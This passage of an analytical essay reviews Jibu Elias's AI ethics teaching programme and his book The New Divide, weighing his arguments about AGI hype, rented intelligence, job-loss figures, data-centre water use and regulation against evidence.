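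The programme is most likely to have a larger effect through the teachers. If each of the 204 taught the material to a new class of 60 every year, they would reach about 12,000 students annually, or nearly 5% of graduates. That is probably optimistic, because the Indian figures average nine students per member of staff, compared with 57 in the first American group. This suggests that many of the Indian staff attended training or events but did not teach a revised course.

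These counts measure reach, and no known study examines what the Indian students learned or did differently afterwards. American universities have made a few attempts to evaluate such teaching. Bemidji State University had experts assess teaching modules more than 40 times, which tests the material but not its effect on students. Researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, went further. According to the Mozilla Foundation's summary, they gave all their first-year computing students similar basic lessons on bias and privacy, and had one group also discuss the issues with classmates throughout the course.

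The students easily saw that technology could harm people because of their race or gender, but had much more trouble working out who was responsible and what to do about it. Over time, they tended to remember the issues closest to their own identity. If Indian students respond the same way, courses that mainly raise awareness will fail to address accountability, which Elias told the Stimson panel Indian companies and public bodies were unsure about.

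Graduates also need jobs where they can use what they learned. A junior programmer doing back-end work for a client can seldom reject a dataset or insist on a test. Digital Futures Lab had recommended that Mozilla run workshops through college placement offices and arrange internships with outside companies, which would at least have brought employers into the programme.

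## The New Divide and its argument about power

Elias turns to the ownership of AI systems in *The New Divide: Power, Control and the Cost of AI*, published in 2026 by Context, an imprint of India's Westland Books. Booksellers' description of the book, almost certainly written by the publisher, lists four charges against AI: mass job losses, deepening bias, a rapid concentration of power in large technology firms, and heavy environmental damage.

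The publisher also promises "a vital perspective from the Global South". Elias is well placed to offer one because he has worked on AI policy from India for most of a decade. But that perspective is hard to see in *Intelligence is now a product. You can rent eloquence with a subscription* (2026), an excerpt from the book on the Indian news site ThePrint. The five people Elias names in it are all known for their work at North American companies or universities. That is understandable in a passage about Silicon Valley's forecasts, but evidence of a distinct southern viewpoint would have to come from other parts of the book.

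The *Hindustan Times* review *The New Divide by Jibu Elias* (22 August 2026) has tags for gig workers, chatbots, biases, AI hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the journalist Karen Hao. The tags suggest the review's subjects but not the reviewer's opinion. The Living Library, a website on innovation in governance, also listed the book but only reprinted the publisher's description.

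### The "myth of arrival"

In the passage in ThePrint, Elias discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as AI capable of human-level reasoning and problem-solving across many fields. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has suggested that it could come within the decade, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects steep progress towards it. Elias calls this way of talking the "myth of arrival", because it treats AGI as a threshold that everyone will recognise once someone crosses it.

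Elias points out that nobody has agreed on a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Engineers can score a speech recogniser by counting the words it gets wrong, but they have no such measure for general intelligence. Companies can therefore present a larger model or a better benchmark score as a step towards AGI when it may only reflect more computing power. Elias thinks this vagueness makes the term useful for framing competition between countries, justifying urgent regulation and raising money, since investors are more likely to fund a future that looks inevitable.

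He is right that there is no test, but this proves less than he suggests. A vague term can still have clear cases. Nearly everyone would apply the label to a system that could do almost any desk job, even if they disagreed about slightly less capable systems. The lack of a definition is a good reason to distrust exact dates, but a weaker reason to doubt that a large change is coming.

Elias gives no example of an AGI claim that influenced investment, though the mechanism is plausible. The Wire, another Indian news site, described AI as "still deeply unprofitable" in an article that discussed the New Delhi summit. A company that spends more than it earns has to persuade investors that its future is promising, and AGI is about as big a promise as it can make. But a motive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false, just as some drugs work even though their makers profit when people believe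 they do.

### Cold fusion and the Mechanical Turk

Elias compares AGI with cold fusion. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced fusion energy on a laboratory bench, but researchers elsewhere failed to reproduce the result. The comparison works as a warning about publicity, since the announcement ran far ahead of the evidence, but it is less useful as a guide to AI. The chemists claimed a result that others could test, while AGI is a forecast, so there is nothing to replicate yet. The systems behind that forecast do exist, and several rival companies have built them independently, which is roughly the kind of replication that cold fusion lacked.

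His other examples are the ether, a substance that physicists once thought carried light, and the canals that astronomers believed they saw on Mars. The canals match his argument most closely, because the observers mistook the marks for the work of intelligent beings.

From three examples, all of them claims that failed, he concludes that breakthroughs "rarely arrive on schedule". They can also arrive early. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, and a reactor was running nine years later. Similarly, Lambert (2024), in *AI and robots in 2025*, admitted that a 2019 study by his firm, Oxford Economics, had underestimated how quickly advanced AI would mature and spread.

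Elias's literary agency, Siyahi, also mentions a comparison to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside, in its description of *The New Divide*. The comparison fits the people whose work AI companies seldom advertise, such as those who label training data for low pay, but it doesn't fit what AI systems can do, because a modern chess program plays without a hidden human.

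### Pattern prediction and proofs

Elias contrasts the forecasts with the views of Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, who in his summary regard current models as "sophisticated engines of pattern prediction, not minds". He also cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system do what people want. Sutskever is an odd choice to support the sceptics, because the problem he describes is urgent only if such a system may be coming.

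Events since the book came out have weakened this part of the argument. In November 2026, a proof made with AI confirmed the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The proof of the main result is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step, so a proof that only sounds right will fail.

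"Pattern prediction" may still accurately describe how the models work, but we can no longer infer from it what they can't do. Elias can fairly reply that a proof is no evidence of a mind, and that mathematics has unusually clear right answers, so success there may not carry over to running a hospital. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that the real goal of mathematics is understanding. That is close to Elias's worry about intelligence "detached from experience". However, his remark that the horizon of AGI "recedes" looks wrong after such a year.

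### When companies ask to slow down

In autumn 2026, some of the leaders Elias accuses of promoting inevitability asked for a slowdown. Amodei called for one in September, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

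Elias also mentions the use of AGI to justify urgent regulation, and these calls fit that use better than a simple story about hype for investors, because delay costs money. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would bend the rules to their own advantage, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The Associated Press had reported in September that chatbot subscribers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

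The suspicion is reasonable, since compliance costs favour large companies. But if boasting and warning both count as proof of self-interest, nothing a company says could count against the theory. It is more useful to ask how much a company would give up under a measure it proposes. Amodei said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which is a real sacrifice in a race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic could lose much more if the government had the power to block training, so the proposed law is better evidence of sincerity than the delay.

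### Intelligence for rent

Elias makes a second, independent argument that companies have already turned intelligence into a product. Customers rent it through a subscription or an API and often pay by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. He thinks people should worry less about when AGI will arrive and more about what happens "if intelligence itself becomes infrastructure".

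Suppose a chain of Indian clinics rents a model to write up patients' notes. If the supplier doubles the price or withdraws the model, the clinics must pay, find another supplier or go back to typing. They face the same choice whether the model is a pattern predictor or a mind, and whether AGI comes in two years or never. A more capable model would probably make them more dependent, because they would give it more of their work.

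Price can create a divide too. A year of a $20 monthly subscription would equal about 8% of India's average annual economic output per person, based on a $4 trillion economy and 1.4 billion people. Companies can charge less in poorer countries, but they then decide who can afford access. Charging by the token can also penalise speakers of some languages. Many models split Indian-language text into more tokens than the same text in English, so a question may cost more to ask in Odia.

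Elias overstates how new it is to rent out intelligence, since lawyers and accountants have long sold their thinking by the hour. But they own the skill they sell, while the owner of a model can sell one skill to millions of customers at once and keep the income. That difference is a stronger point about power than his claim that the value of thought now depends on server costs. He also fears that companies will design rented intelligence to keep people engaged, but he offers no evidence. On a flat subscription, extra use costs the company money, although it still wants customers to renew.

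Renting can also bring expertise to people who have no specialist nearby, as the OECD article "AI for All" stressed. Even the IndiaAI Mission, which Elias has praised, rents out chips by the hour. The harm depends on who sets the terms and how easily a customer can leave. Open-weight models, which he recommended to the Stimson panel in January, make it easier to leave, but he doesn't mention them in his passage on rented intelligence.

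### The job figures

Siyahi writes that 1.7 million jobs have "already vanished since 2000" and cites predictions of "375 million more disappearing by 2030", but names no source for either number. The same wording appears in the agency's earlier listing for *The New Divide*, written when the book was still forthcoming and subtitled *AI, Ethics, and Global Inequities*. The text contains the phrase "As we leave 2023 behind", so it is a poor guide to what Elias finally wrote about jobs.

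The first number matches Oxford Economics' *How Robots Change the World* (2019), the study that Lambert later reviewed. It is a count of manufacturing jobs that robots had replaced, including 550,000 in China, 400,000 in Europe and 260,000 in the United States, according to TechRepublic's *robots will kill 20m manufacturing jobs by 2030*. These jobs were lost to factory machines, years before chatbots became popular. Oxford Economics expected up to 20 million manufacturing jobs to disappear by 2030, but Silicon UK's *Robots To Replace 20 Million Factory Jobs* reported that the firm also expected robots to create jobs as fast as they removed them. A World Bank report from the same year had found that automation's effect on jobs worldwide was negligible so far.

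The 375 million figure matches *Jobs lost, jobs gained*, a 2017 study by the consultancy McKinsey. In its summary, McKinsey (2024) estimates that automation could displace 400 to 800 million people by 2030, of whom 75 to 375 million might have to switch to a different category of occupation. Siyahi's number is therefore the top of that range, based on the fastest adoption McKinsey considered, and it counts people changing occupation. If adoption followed the existing trend, fewer than 10 million would have to switch. CBS News' *375 Million Jobs May Be Automated By 2030, Study Suggests* makes the same mistake in its headline, although the story correctly describes workers switching occupations.

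Siyahi uses the two numbers to challenge the "optimistic view" that AI will create as many jobs as it displaces. But both studies tended to support that view. McKinsey thought that in most of its scenarios there could be enough work for full employment.

The studies offer more support for the doubts about retraining that Siyahi says the book raises. McKinsey found that if some displaced workers took years to find new jobs, average wages in 2030 would be lower than otherwise. Oxford Economics found that robots led to almost twice as many manufacturing job losses in lower-skilled regions.

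McKinsey was less worried about automation in India, because low wages gave employers little reason to replace people. It thought the harder task was finding work for a labour force that would grow by 138 million people by 2030. The wage argument applies better to robots than to software, since a chatbot may cost less than even a badly paid clerk. McKinsey listed data processing and back-office work among the easiest jobs to automate, and many Indians do such work for foreign clients. Lambert wrote in 2024 that the digital divide had widened and that developing countries reliant on cheap labour might struggle to compete. This supports the book's title better than the figure of 375 million does.

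### Data centres and water

India's data-centre boom gives some support to the publisher's charges about corporate power and the environment. In *Whose water is AI drinking in India?*, an April 2026 opinion piece for Dialogue Earth, a group of academics put the first wave of investment pledges at $167.5 billion, 134 times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, although companies don't always build what they pledge. The pledges came from Microsoft, whose fellowship programme supported Elias's much warmer account of the company in 2025, and from Amazon, Google and the Adani Group. Adani, an Indian conglomerate, pledged $100 billion of the total, so some of the new owners are Indian, and a divide between rich and poor countries is only part of the problem.

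The academics expect the harm to fall on people who are already shortest of water, including Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, and Adivasis, India's indigenous peoples. In the version Eco-Business published, the academics add that only about half of data-centre operators worldwide tracked their water use in 2020, and just 10% did so at every site. Those figures are old and don't measure the damage in India, but they show why promises to save water are hard to check. When Elias spoke to the Stimson panel, he treated electricity, land and permits mainly as bottlenecks. Faster permits could make the water problem worse if officials don't first ask where the water will come from.

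### The call for regulation

The publisher warns of "a very small window of action" and insists that "we need guidelines now". The tone is far more urgent than in Elias's 2025 study for Stimson, where he defended light-touch regulation. But India already had largely voluntary guidelines from November 2025, so the call would go beyond existing policy only if it were for binding rules. Neither the publisher nor Elias, in his passage on AGI, proposes any.

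Amodei's plan is much more specific, but its main measures deal with the training of very powerful models. They wouldn't lower the price of access, help a displaced clerk or make a data centre report its water use. This supports Elias's view that AGI has become a political category as well as a technical one. Lawmakers who focus on future systems may neglect the terms on which people rent current ones, even if everyone warning them is sincere.

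Elias's comparison with electricity suggests what binding rules might cover. In many countries, regulators limit what power companies can charge and when they can cut a customer off. An equivalent rule for AI could require a supplier to give clinics several months' notice before withdrawing a model they rely on.
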